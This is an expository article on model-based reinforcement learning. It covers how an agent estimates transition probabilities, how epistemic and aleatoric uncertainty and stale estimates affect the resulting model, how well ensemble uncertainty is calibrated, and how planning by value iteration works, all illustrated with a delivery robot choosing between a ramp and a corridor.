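# Model-based reinforcement learning with uncertain and outdated transition estimates

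## Transition models and the ways they can be wrong

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a program or a robot, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. A model-based agent also estimates from experience how likely each outcome of each action is, and it uses this estimate, its transition model, to decide how to act. Errors in the model can lead to bad decisions even when the decision procedure is sound. In a small problem, the model may be a table of probabilities. A transition model learned by a neural network is usually called a world model, and it often predicts compressed internal states instead of raw observations. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that agents built on language models now also use world models successfully.

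### The Markov decision process

The usual mathematical description of the problem is the Markov decision process, which grew out of operations research in the 1950s. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities, rewards and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. At each time step, the agent observes the current state s and picks an action a. The environment then returns a reward and a next state s′. The transition probability p(s′ | s, a) is the chance that taking action a in state s leads to s′. For each pair of state and action, these probabilities add up to 1.

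Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), describes a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. Its state is the charge of its battery, high or low. It can search for cans or wait for someone to bring it one, and when its battery is low it can also return to its base and recharge. A search that begins on a low battery leaves the battery low with probability β and drains it completely with probability 1 − β. If the battery is drained, someone has to rescue the robot and the reward is −3. Whether a search on a low battery is worth the risk depends on β, which a learning robot has to estimate.

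The Markov condition requires that the probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the state has to contain everything about the past that affects the future. Sutton and Barto also count anything the agent cannot change at will as part of the environment, which normally includes a robot's own motors and mechanical linkages. By this definition, a worn wheel is a change in the environment, just as a wet floor is.

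A policy is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. It may be random, in which case π(a | s) denotes the probability of action a in state s. The agent's aim is a high return, the discounted sum of the rewards to come:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0 only the next reward counts. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step for ever adds up to 10. The value of a state under a policy is the return that the agent can expect on average if it starts there and follows the policy. Values obey a recursive rule, the Bellman equation:

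v(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γv(s′)]

Here R(s, a, s′) is the reward for the transition. The value of a state is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the actions the policy may pick and the states that may follow. An optimal policy has the highest attainable value in every state, and at least one such policy always exists. The transition probabilities weight every term in the equation. If the agent has the wrong probability for a transition out of a state, it miscalculates the value of that state and, through v(s′), the values of the states that lead to it.

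### The ramp and the corridor

For example, a delivery robot has to carry a parcel across a building by either a ramp or a corridor. The ramp is the better route if all goes well, but the robot may fall on it, while the corridor always works.

| Action | Outcome | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp | Parcel arrives | p | +10 |
| Ramp | Robot falls | 1 − p | −40 |
| Corridor | Parcel arrives | 1 | +5 |

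Suppose that the delivery ends either way and that the choice of route has no effect on later deliveries. The robot can then ignore the discount factor, since, as Sutton and Barto point out, an agent whose actions affect only the immediate reward does best by maximizing that reward each time. The average reward on the ramp is

10p − 40(1 − p) = 50p − 40.

The ramp is better than the corridor on average when 50p − 40 > 5, or p > 0.9. The threshold is so high because a successful crossing brings only 5 more than the corridor, while a fall brings 45 less, so the robot needs more than nine successes for every fall.

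In this example, the robot knows the rewards and only has to learn p. This is a simplification, because the reward function is formally part of the model too. Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2020) also focus on transitions in their survey *Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, arguing that a reward is a single extra number to predict and usually easier to learn.

### Learning with and without a model

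The robot could also choose a route without estimating p, by keeping a running average of the reward from each route and taking the route with the higher average. This is model-free learning, in which the agent learns values or a policy directly from experience. If the operator raises the penalty for a fall, a model-based robot keeps its estimate of p and recalculates immediately, whereas a model-free robot has to experience falls under the new penalty before its average reflects the change.

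Sutton and Barto define a model as anything an agent can use to predict how the environment will respond to its actions, and planning as any computation that uses a model to produce or improve a policy. According to Moerland and colleagues, an agent with a model can return to the same state as often as it likes and try different actions there, in any order, while an agent without one has to continue from wherever its last action took it. They reserve the term "model-based reinforcement learning" for methods that also store a policy or value function for the whole state space, which excludes a robot that searches its learned model afresh at every junction and then discards the result. The narrower definition matters little here, because a wrong model affects such a robot in the same way. Whether the agent learned its model or was given it does matter. AlphaZero, a program that plans with a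 known model, can disregard uncertainty about that model, but the delivery robot has to account for it because its model is learned.

The main advantage of a model is that it lets an agent learn more from limited experience. In one of Sutton and Barto's experiments, agents learned to navigate a small maze of 47 states. An agent that learned only from real steps needed about 25 episodes to reach near-optimal performance, while one that added 50 simulated steps from its learned model after each real step needed three. Conditions were ideal for the model because the maze was deterministic and did not change, so everything that entered the model was correct. Model-free methods are simpler and are not affected by biases in the design of a model.

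The boundary between model-based and model-free learning is also less sharp in neural networks than in theory. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) notes reports of model-free agents that develop what look like internal representations of the world without being given an explicit model.

Sutton and Barto distinguish distribution models, which list all possible outcomes with their probabilities, from sample models, which produce one outcome at a time, drawn according to those probabilities. Their example is the sum of a dozen dice. A short program can roll twelve simulated dice and add them up, but listing the 61 possible sums with their probabilities takes more work and is more error-prone. Distribution models are stronger because they can always generate samples. For the delivery robot, a distribution model contains the estimate of p itself, which can be compared directly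 with 0.9. A sample model returns an arrival or a fall for each query, so the robot has to query it many times and count the outcomes to estimate p.

Explicit lists are mostly practical in small state spaces, according to Moerland and colleagues, and for high-dimensional problems researchers have had most success with neural networks that generate samples. A network trained instead to predict a single next state by minimizing squared error learns the average of the possible next states. On the ramp, where the robot finishes either at the top or on the floor, such a network would predict a position in between, where the robot never finishes.

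### Three causes of a wrong model

Sutton and Barto give three reasons why a model may be incorrect. The environment may be random and the agent may have seen only a limited number of samples. The agent may have learned the model with function approximation, using a formula or network that imperfectly extends what it has seen to similar cases. Or the environment may have changed in ways the agent has not yet observed. In all three cases, planning is likely to produce a suboptimal policy.

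The delivery robot can run into each of these errors. After a handful of lucky crossings, its estimate of p is too high. If it has crossed only with light parcels, its network may predict the same success with heavy ones, even though it has no data on them. And if the ramp has worn smooth since the robot last used it, even a long and careful record is out of date.

Researchers sort such cases by whether the uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the environment, which more data does not remove. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge and shrinks as relevant data accumulate. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the first with a coin toss and the second with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili may give even odds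 in both cases, but can resolve only the second by checking a dictionary.

*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty in a Markov decision process. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from random transitions and rewards, and epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the true transition and reward functions. On the ramp, a robot with p = 0.95 still falls about once in twenty crossings because of aleatoric uncertainty, while not knowing p is epistemic uncertainty. A robot may face much of one and little of the other. *A Review of Robot Learning for Manipulation* (2019) describes a robot that has to handle a container of unknown mass. Its predictions are probabilistic because it does not know the mass, and it can narrow them down by interacting with the container.

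Hüllermeier and Waegeman count both the error from too few samples and the error from poor generalization as epistemic. Randomness is why the robot needs many crossings to learn p, but the gap between its estimate and the true p is a gap in its knowledge, and more crossings close it. They divide epistemic uncertainty into two components. Approximation uncertainty is the distance between the predictor the learner has found and the best one in the class it searches. Model uncertainty is the distance between that best predictor and the truth. Sampling error belongs to the first component, while imperfect generalization can belong to either. With a flexible class such as neural networks, model uncertainty nearly disappears, and the remaining uncertainty comes mostly from a shortage of data. A class that is too rigid keeps its error however many samples arrive, until somebody chooses a richer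 one.

A single probability does not show how much the learner knows about the process it describes. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show that a learner who knows a coin is fair and a learner who considers every possible bias equally likely both predict heads with probability 1/2. Similarly, a transition model may contain the figure 0.9 for the ramp after ten crossings or after ten thousand, and the planner receives the same number in both cases.

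The division also depends on what the state includes. Suppose the robot falls mainly when the ramp is wet, but it has no moisture sensor. The falls then look random. With a sensor, much of that randomness becomes predictable, although the robot now has to learn two success probabilities and needs data for both. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on uncertainty in classification, likewise notes that more samples of the same kind do not reduce aleatoric uncertainty, but measuring additional features can. Whether a change in the weather counts as a change in the environment also depends on the state, because rain shifts the transition probabilities only if the state leaves out moisture.

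### Why a stale estimate is different

An estimate is stale when the agent fitted it to data from before a change in the environment and has not yet corrected it. Suppose a ramp's surface has worn smooth since a robot estimated its probability of crossing successfully. The robot doesn't know the current probability, but the usual remedy of more data fails if the data comes from before the change. Another thousand old crossings would make the estimate of the old probability more precise without showing how far the probability has moved. If the robot averages old and new crossings together, extra old data makes its estimate of the current probability worse, because each new crossing then carries less weight.

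The agent's own measure of its uncertainty can mislead it here. *EUBRL* (2025) proves that, for a standard count-based estimate, a variance measure of epistemic uncertainty falls at least as fast as 1/n, where n is the number of visits to a state and action. The formula depends on the counts and the prior assumptions but not on when the visits took place, so it gives the same low figure the day before the change and the day after. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the general problem with a coin whose bias may change between tosses, perhaps because someone has swapped the coin. A confidence interval from earlier tosses assumes that they all came from the same coin. Without that assumption, they write, even assessing the uncertainty becomes difficult, if not impossible. The learner may also encounter an outcome it never allowed for, such as when someone locks a gate at the top of the ramp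 and the robot neither arrives nor falls.

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) argues that whether an uncertainty is reducible depends on how data are gathered as well as on the uncertainty itself. It constructs a prediction problem in which the answer depends entirely on a hidden variable with two equally likely values. Data from the situations the system meets in use carry no information about that variable, so no amount of such data lowers the uncertainty. Yet none of the uncertainty is aleatoric, and a single observation of another kind removes it completely. The construction does not involve change over time, but the conclusion also applies to the ramp. New crossings can reduce the robot's uncertainty about the ramp's present condition and old ones cannot, though the robot needs more than one new crossing because falls are random.

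A transition model can stay inaccurate after the dynamics change, even with new data, if the agent treats old and new data alike. Moerland and colleagues illustrate this with a small neural network fitted to 150 points from one set of dynamics. They then changed the dynamics, drew 50 new points and fitted the network to all 200 together. The resulting curve matched the new dynamics poorly because three quarters of the points came from the old ones.

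## Estimating outcome probabilities from experience

With few states and actions, an agent can learn its transition model by counting. It keeps a table in which the entry N(s, a, s′) is the number of times that action a in state s has led to next state s′, and it adds one to the matching entry after every step. N(s, a), the sum of these entries over all next states, is the number of times the agent has tried a in s. The estimated probability of each outcome is its share of the tries:

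p̂(s′ | s, a) = N(s, a, s′) / N(s, a)

The hat distinguishes the estimate from the true probability p. The estimates for one state and action make up one row of the model. *A Survey on Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2022) identifies this rule as the maximum-likelihood estimate, the row that makes the observed outcomes most probable. The estimate converges to the true row as the number of tries grows, if the environment stays the same.

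Suppose the delivery robot has crossed the ramp 100 times, arriving 95 times and falling five times. Its estimate of p is 95/100 = 0.95. This is above the break-even value of 0.9, and the ramp's estimated average reward is 50 × 0.95 − 40 = 7.5, compared with 5 for the corridor.

The robot does not need to store the individual crossings to keep this estimate up to date. After the nth crossing, it calculates

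p̂ₙ = p̂ₙ₋₁ + (xₙ − p̂ₙ₋₁)/n,

where xₙ is 1 if the parcel arrived and 0 if the robot fell. A fall on crossing 101 lowers the estimate from 0.95 to about 0.94, whereas a fall on crossing 11, after ten arrivals, lowers it from 1 to 0.91. Every crossing has the same weight in the result, however long ago it took place. Other step sizes favour recent crossings, which matters once the ramp itself can change.

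Counting works badly with very little data. If the agent crosses three times and arrives each time, p̂ is 1, and a plan based on it does not account for a possible fall. For an action the agent has never tried, the formula gives 0/0, which is undefined. Luo and colleagues instead assign equal probabilities to all states and the lowest possible reward, but these placeholders are not based on any evidence about the action.

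### Adding a prior

Bayesian estimation handles small samples better because it starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the possible values of p before any crossings. For two outcomes, the usual choice is the Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to

p^(α−1) (1 − p)^(β−1).

With α = β = 1, all values of p between 0 and 1 are equally likely. After k arrivals and m falls, Bayes' rule gives the updated distribution, called the posterior, which is also a Beta distribution, with parameters α + k and β + m. The update therefore still only requires counting, and the prior acts like a few imaginary crossings added to the record. The posterior mean is (α + k)/(α + β + k + m).

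With the uniform prior and 95 arrivals in 100 crossings, the posterior mean is 96/102, or about 0.94, and the posterior standard deviation is about 0.023. The robot has good evidence for the ramp, but there is still a probability of roughly 5% that p is below 0.9, which would make the corridor the better route.

The prior matters most at the start. After three arrivals in three crossings, the posterior mean is 4/5, which gives the ramp an average reward of 0 and favours the corridor. The robot needs nine arrivals in a row before the posterior mean passes 0.9, whereas the maximum-likelihood estimate passes it after one.

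For more than two outcomes, the Dirichlet distribution replaces the Beta. It has one parameter αᵢ for each possible next state i, and the posterior mean for that state is

(αᵢ + Nᵢ) / (Σⱼ αⱼ + N),

where Nᵢ is the number of times the state followed and N is the number of tries. Setting every αᵢ to 1 seems neutral but has a strong effect when there are many states. Imagine that the robot divides the building into 1,000 cells and that an action has taken it to the same cell 100 times out of 100. The posterior mean for that cell is only 101/1,100, or about 0.09, because the prior contributes 1,000 imaginary tries. With αᵢ = 1/1,000, it is 0.99. The smaller parameters express the belief that each action leads to only a few cells, which is more realistic for a robot that moves a short distance at a time.

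### How far off a row can be

A concentration bound limits the probability that an estimate from a given number of samples is far from the truth. It needs no prior. The usual measure of error for a whole row is the L1 distance, the sum over next states of the absolute difference between the estimated and true probability. It ranges from 0 to 2. If the robot estimates p at 0.95 and the true value is 0.90, the probabilities of arriving and falling are each off by 0.05, so the L1 distance is 0.1.

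*Worst-Case Regret Bounds for Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2019) gives the standard inequality, which comes from Weissman and colleagues. For n independent observations and S possible next states,

P(‖p̂ − p‖₁ ≥ ε) ≤ (2^S − 2) exp(−nε²/2).

The factor 2^S − 2 is the number of sets of next states whose estimated probability can be wrong. There are 2^S sets in total, but the empty set and the full set can have no error. The L1 distance is twice the largest error in the probability of any set, such as "somewhere on the ground floor". For a single set, the probability of an error of ε/2 or more in a given direction is at most exp(−nε²/2), and the proof adds up this bound over the 2^S − 2 sets.

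*Robust Policy Optimization with Baseline Guarantees* (2015) solves the inequality for the error. With probability at least 1 − δ,

‖p̂ − p‖₁ ≤ √( (2/n) ln((2^S − 2)/δ) ).

For δ = 0.05, the right-hand side has these values:

| Possible next states | 100 visits | 1,000 visits | 10,000 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 1.20 | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| 1,000 | above 2 (no information) | 1.18 | 0.37 |

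Halving the error takes four times as many visits. The number of visits needed for a given accuracy also grows roughly in proportion to S, the number of possible next states, because the logarithm of 2^S grows in proportion to S.

For the ramp, the bound after 100 crossings is 0.27, so p could be as low as about 0.81. To rule out values below 0.9 with this bound, the robot would need about 740 crossings at the same success rate. The Beta posterior gave a much narrower range because it takes into account that nearly all the crossings succeeded, and outcomes vary less when p is close to 1, whereas the inequality holds for every value of p, including 0.5, where outcomes vary most. A guarantee that covers many rows at once is looser still. For 1,000 pairs of state and action with two outcomes each, the bound after 100 visits to each pair rises from 0.27 to 0.46.

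The inequality also requires independent observations, which an agent's experience may not provide. *Off-policy evaluation for MDPs with unknown structure* (2015) notes that later observations in a trajectory may depend on earlier ones and derives a separate bound for that case. An agent also decides when to repeat an action based partly on earlier results. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) handles this by analyzing the data as if the environment had drawn all the outcomes for each state and action in advance and revealed the next one at each visit. The agent's choices then affect when it sees an outcome but not what the outcome is. The proof applies the inequality to every possible number of visits at once, which makes the logarithm in the bound larger. For an action with no visits, the paper sets the allowed error to 2, so every possible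 row remains consistent with the evidence.

### Gaps left by the agent's own choices

An agent that mostly takes its preferred actions learns little about the others, so some of its mistakes become permanent. Suppose the true p is 0.95 and the robot, after a first trial of the ramp, always takes the route with the higher estimated reward. A fall on any of its first nine crossings lowers its maximum-likelihood estimate below 0.9, and it switches permanently to the corridor. This happens with probability 1 − 0.95⁹, or about 37%, even though the ramp is the better route. Further crossings tend to correct an estimate that is too high, but an estimate that is too low stays too low because the robot stops using the ramp.

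R-MAX, an algorithm that Luo and colleagues describe, avoids this by being optimistic about unfamiliar actions. If the agent has tried an action fewer than K times in a state, its model treats the action as earning the maximum reward and leaving the state unchanged. Planning with this model leads the agent to try the action until it has K samples, after which the model uses the observed frequencies. The agent may fail many times while collecting these samples. With K = 100 and a ramp on which p is really 0.5, the robot would fall about 50 times before it learned to prefer the corridor.

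The policy that collected the data also determines the conditions in which the agent tried each action. If the operator keeps the robot off the ramp when it rains, a record of 95 arrivals in 100 crossings covers only a dry ramp. Recordings of a skilled operator have the same limitation. *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models* (2023), which studies learning from experts, derives its sample requirements only for the state-action pairs that the expert visits. For neural networks, Luo and colleagues write the training error as an average over the states and actions that the data-collecting policy produces. A network can therefore have a low average error and still predict badly for actions that this policy rarely took.

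### Gaussian processes

A robot whose state includes its speed, the slope and the weight of its parcel hardly ever encounters exactly the same state twice, so separate counts for each state are no longer useful. It has to generalize from similar cases. A Gaussian process does this with a kernel, a function κ that measures how similar two inputs are. The model stores the past inputs and outcomes themselves, along with a few kernel settings. For a new input x, it predicts a normal distribution with

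mean = k(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y
variance = κ(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k(x).

Here y is the list of stored outcomes, K contains the similarities between stored inputs, k(x) contains their similarities to x, σ² is the noise variance and I is the identity matrix. The mean is a weighted combination of past outcomes in which similar cases generally count for more. The variance is the epistemic uncertainty about the underlying function, and adding σ² gives the total uncertainty about the next observation.

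For example, suppose the robot must predict how far it will slide back on the ramp with parcels of different weights, and it has made only one crossing, with a 5 kg parcel. With a standard bell-shaped kernel, a length scale of 2 kg, a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.1, the epistemic variance is about 0.09 at 5 kg and 0.67 at 7 kg. At 11 kg it is almost exactly its prior value of 1, so the crossing with a light parcel provides almost no information about a crossing with a heavy one.

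The formula for the variance does not include the outcomes y. With the kernel settings fixed, a surprising crossing therefore reduces the variance as much as an expected one. Like a visit count, the variance depends on where the data are, not on whether they agree.

Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026) note in *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* that early model-based work often used Gaussian processes, but that these scale poorly to large amounts of data. The standard calculation uses a matrix with a row and a column for every stored transition. The amount of computation grows with the cube of the number of transitions, so ten times as much data takes about a thousand times as much computation.

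### Ensembles of probabilistic networks

Neural networks can handle far more data because the size of the model does not grow with the number of transitions. A probabilistic network takes a state and an action and predicts a normal distribution over the next state, with mean μ and variance σ². According to Luo and colleagues, training usually minimizes a loss that has this form in one dimension:

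(s′ − μ)²/σ² + ln σ²

The left-hand term grows when the error is large relative to the predicted spread. The logarithm grows with the spread, which keeps the network from escaping the penalty for errors by predicting a very wide distribution. The loss is lowest when σ² matches the actual average squared error, so the predicted variance can represent aleatoric uncertainty. On the ramp, though, a single normal distribution is still centred between the two real outcomes, just like the prediction of a network that outputs only the average.

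One such network gives no separate measure of epistemic uncertainty. An ensemble provides one by training several networks on the same task, each with different random initial weights and often with its own random resample of the data. The networks tend to agree where the data determine the answer and to differ elsewhere. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, defines the disagreement among M members as the average squared distance of their predictions f̂ₘ from the ensemble mean μ:

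u(s, a) = (1/M) Σₘ ‖f̂ₘ(s, a) − μ(s, a)‖²

Suppose five networks predict slides of 9, 10, 10, 10 and 11 cm with a light parcel, each with a standard deviation of 3 cm. Their disagreement is 0.4 cm² and the predicted random variance is 9 cm², so nearly all the uncertainty is aleatoric. With a heavy parcel, the same networks predict 4, 9, 14, 18 and 25 cm. Their disagreement is about 52 cm², and the robot could reduce it by making some crossings with heavy parcels.

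*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) argues that the widely used variance of ensemble predictions mixes the two kinds of uncertainty, and instead measures how much the members' whole predicted distributions differ. The two also get mixed when an agent simulates the future by picking a random member at each step, because the differences between members then look like noise in the environment. Frauenknecht and colleagues illustrate this with a one-dimensional random walk, for which the simulated paths spread out much more than the real ones.

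### The latent dynamics of DreamerV3

If a robot observes through a camera, predicting the next state means predicting thousands of pixels. A latent dynamics model instead compresses each image into a short internal code and predicts the next code. DreamerV3 (Hafner et al., *Nature*, 2025) is a prominent example.

*Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht et al., 2026) describes the recurrent state-space model, the design behind the Dreamer agents. The model's internal state has a deterministic part, which works as a memory of earlier observations and actions, and a random part. An encoder infers the random part from the current image and the memory. A transition network predicts the same part from the memory and the last action, without the image. Other networks predict the reward and reconstruct the image. Training penalizes errors in the reconstructions and reward predictions, as well as differences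 between the encoder's distribution and the transition network's. The agent can then imagine a future without further images by running the transition network on its own predictions, which is called a rollout.

In DreamerV2 and DreamerV3, the random part consists of categorical variables. The version Berger and colleagues tested has 32 of them, each with 32 possible values. Unlike a single normal distribution, categorical variables can give substantial probability to two separate outcomes, such as an arrival and a fall, and little to anything in between.

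The model stores what it has learned in its network weights and predicts a reward and probabilities for the next code. These probabilities don't separate out epistemic uncertainty. To estimate it, Berger and colleagues trained five additional networks to predict the next internal state and measured how far their predictions differed. This disagreement is about the code, so its link to the physical world depends on what the code contains. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, Vakalis (2026) compared six internal quantities at four stages of DreamerV3's training. Only the encoder's full distribution over codes reliably contained the task variable she was looking for. Rollouts use single codes drawn from that distribution, which did not reliably contain the variable.

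### Experience in the weights and in the replay buffer

A count table keeps an agent's experience in one place, and each new transition changes the estimate immediately. A Gaussian process also keeps it in one place, as stored data. A neural agent normally keeps its experience in both a replay buffer and its network weights. The buffer holds past transitions, each with a state, an action, a reward and a next state, while the weights hold the effects of all the training so far. The agent draws batches from the buffer and adjusts the weights to predict those transitions better.

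*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) follows this pattern, training an ensemble on the buffer with a likelihood loss at the start of each iteration. Frauenknecht and colleagues give an example with a physical robot, a small self-balancing unicycle called the Mini Wheelbot. The robot sends its data to a laptop, which adds them to the dataset. The ensemble trains on the enlarged dataset, a new policy trains on the ensemble's predictions, and the robot uses that policy to collect more data. After a total of 11 minutes of driving, the policy clearly outperformed a conventional controller at racing.

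The model's predictions may not match the transitions in the buffer. A new transition has no effect on the predictions until the agent trains on it. With a buffer of one million transitions and batches of 256, any given transition comes up about once in 3,900 training steps. Deleting a transition does not undo its effect on the weights. An agent can therefore have recent evidence in its buffer that the ramp is slippery and still predict a safe crossing, or keep making predictions based on crossings it has already deleted.

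### Whether disagreement is calibrated

Researchers use ensemble disagreement both to rank predictions by reliability and to estimate how large the errors will be. An estimate of error size is calibrated if it matches the errors that occur. For a normal distribution, about 68% of outcomes should fall within one predicted standard deviation and about 95% within two. *UNIQ* (2026) describes disagreement in deep ensembles as a reliable sign of epistemic uncertainty in regions the training data do not cover, but notes that its scale depends on the task.

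A detailed test supports the ranking but not the size. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) examined a published world model of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. The model predicts 45 measurements of the robot's body and joints, using five output heads on one shared network. Singh divided the available recording, ten 20-second episodes, into 20 non-overlapping trajectories. On each trajectory, the model predicted up to 368 steps ahead, or about seven seconds.

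At 100 steps, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.90, where 1 would mean the same order throughout. Disagreement also ranked the errors better than the number of steps ahead did, so it reflected more than the greater difficulty of long forecasts. However, only 4.6% of outcomes fell within one predicted standard deviation, and coverage was just 16% even at a single step. To reach 68%, Singh would have had to multiply the predicted spread by 6.6 at one step, by 31 at 100 steps and by 42 at 368. The model's designers do not claim that the spread is calibrated. They subtract it from the reward as a penalty. Changing the penalty's weight could compensate for a constant error in scale, but no single weight can compensate for an error that grows with the length of the forecast.

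Part of the growth occurs because the released code feeds the average of the five predictions back to all the heads, so their differences cannot build up. When Singh let each head continue from its own predictions, coverage at 100 steps rose from 4.6% to 33%. The heads also share 89% of their parameters. Singh trained models and tested them on unseen episodes, again letting each member continue from its own predictions. Shared-network ensembles reached 42% coverage, and ensembles of three fully separate networks reached 48%. Separate networks still fall short because an error that all the members make does not show up as disagreement between them.

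The model's estimate of aleatoric uncertainty had a different fault. The code used the squared error of a random draw from the predicted distribution instead of the likelihood loss. On average, this equals (μ − y)² + σ², where μ and σ are the predicted mean and standard deviation and y is the observed outcome, so training can always lower the loss by shrinking σ towards zero. On artificial data with a known amount of noise, the predicted noise was 22 times too small, but it was almost exactly right with the likelihood loss.

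Singh then tried to correct the disagreement by multiplying it by a separate factor for each forecast length. When Singh fitted the factors on nine episodes and tested them on the tenth, one-standard-deviation coverage for the released model was within ten percentage points of 68% at every length tested. Two-standard-deviation coverage at 100 steps was only 84%, because large errors were more common than in a normal distribution. The correction was less reliable for models that Singh trained and then tested on unseen episodes. Pooled coverage at 100 steps was 67%, but only 72 of 180 individual checks passed.

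The evidence covers one robot with one gait on flat ground, and nobody knows which data the released model trained on. Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, adds that the recording comes from a simulator, since its resets are too exact for a physical robot. This later paper repeats the calibration result on the same recording, so it does not independently confirm it.

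*Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, warns that predictions calibrated on average may not be calibrated in rare cases that matter for safety. Suppose the delivery robot predicts success with probability 0.95 on each of 1,000 crossings and succeeds on 950, so its predictions look perfectly calibrated. If 50 of those crossings were on a wet ramp and only 30 of the 50 succeeded, the success rate on the ramp was 0.60, far below the predicted 0.95.

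Even the ranking can fail when the agent acts differently from the policy that produced its data. Vakalis tested five independently trained predictors on Cheetah, a simulated running task. The rank correlation between their disagreement and their error was 0.68 when the actions came from the task policy. With random actions it was 0.03, with a margin of error that included zero, so disagreement gave almost no information where an agent exploring new behaviour would need it. She compared the two kinds of action only in this family of world models, but the ranking was also useful in two others, where the correlations were 0.78 and 0.42. Adding a measure of distance from the training data improved the ranking slightly in the family for which she designed it, but made it slightly worse in the other two.

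Berger and colleagues found that disagreement can also fall while errors grow. They trained Dreamer-type models on four simulated control tasks, with five runs per task, and chose starting states with especially low or especially high disagreement. From each state, the model predicted 50 steps ahead. The researchers then replayed the same actions in the simulator and compared the predicted body positions with the simulated ones. Errors grew in both groups, but disagreement stayed low in the low group and soon dropped to the same level in the high group. The models also predicted higher rewards than the simulator gave. The researchers' explanation, based on visual inspection of the predicted paths, is that the model drifts back towards familiar internal states, where the ensemble's predictions agree, even though the simulated body is somewhere else.

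The researchers selected the high group for its high disagreement, so some decline was likely by chance alone. That does not explain the low group, where errors accumulated without any rise in disagreement. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) also reports that ensemble disagreement can stay small while a model's predictions diverge from what the agent observes.

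## Turning the estimate into a policy

The simplest way to turn estimated transition probabilities into a policy is certainty equivalence, which means planning as if the estimated model were the true one. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) traces the idea to the dynamic programming literature of the 1950s and describes it as a simple baseline that usually performs competitively.

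After 95 arrivals in 100 crossings, the delivery robot therefore values the ramp at 7.5 and the corridor at 5, and takes the ramp. It would do the same after 19 arrivals in 20 crossings.

### Value iteration

In most tasks the agent makes a series of decisions, so the value of an action depends on what the agent does afterwards. To find the best policy for its model, the agent can use the Bellman equation with two changes. The estimate p̂ replaces the true probability p, and a maximum over actions replaces the average over the actions of a given policy:

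V(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ p̂(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

V appears on both sides of the equation, so the agent solves it iteratively. Value iteration starts with arbitrary values, such as zero everywhere, and uses the right-hand side to calculate a new value for every state. The agent repeats this pass through the states, called a sweep, until the values hardly change, and then picks the action with the highest value in each state.

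For example, suppose the robot starts at a loading dock, where it can either send the parcel up by lift for a guaranteed reward of 6 or drive to the junction and choose between the ramp and the corridor. Driving to the junction earns no reward, and γ is 0.9. The first sweep gives the junction a value of 7.5 and the dock a value of 6, because the calculation for the dock still uses the junction's old value of zero. In the second sweep, driving to the junction is worth 0.9 × 7.5 = 6.75, which is more than the lift's 6, and a third sweep changes nothing. If p̂ were 0.92 instead, the junction would be worth 6 and driving there only 5.4, so the robot would use the lift. The estimate for the ramp therefore affects the robot's choice at the dock.

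Each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so making the error a hundred times smaller takes at most 44 sweeps with γ = 0.9 and 459 with γ = 0.99. According to Sutton and Barto, dynamic programming can solve problems with millions of states on current computers. But backgammon has more than 10²⁰ states, so a single sweep at a million states per second would take about three million years.

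An agent can save computation through prioritized sweeping, in which it keeps a queue of the state-action pairs whose values would change most and updates only those. When a new observation changes a state's value, the agent works backwards through the states that lead to it. Sutton and Barto report that this often speeds up planning in mazes by a factor of 5 to 10.

Real-time dynamic programming instead updates the states that the agent visits on real or simulated trips. In a simulated car race with 9,115 reachable states, it needed about 127,600 updates to find a good policy, while value iteration needed 252,784 to converge. Most of the difference came from the stopping rule, because value iteration already had a nearly optimal policy after 136,725 updates and the remaining updates refined the values.

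*Reinforcement Learning: A Survey* (1996) describes two ways to combine such planning with learning. The agent can learn a model, plan once and then act, but if the environment changes, its policy may become suboptimal without anyone noticing. Alternatively, it can keep re-estimating the model and recalculate the policy at every step, which takes much more computation.

### How much data certainty equivalence needs

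Ignoring uncertainty may seem careless, but certainty equivalence makes nearly the best possible use of data that cover every action evenly. Agarwal, Kakade and Yang (2019), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal*, studied an agent with a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action. The agent queries it N times for each pair, estimates the model by counting, and solves the estimated model accurately. With probability at least 1 − δ, the resulting policy is within about ε of optimal in every state if N is at least

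cγ log(c|S||A| / ((1 − γ)δ)) / ((1 − γ)³ε²).

Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, c is a constant, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. For ε up to 1, earlier lower bounds show that every method needs at least this many samples on the hardest problems, up to constant and logarithmic factors.

Halving ε takes four times as many samples. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99, so that the agent looks further ahead, takes about 1,000 times as many for the same ε. Part of this increase occurs because the highest possible value also rises from 10 to 100. If ε is a fixed percentage of that maximum, the factor is only about 10.

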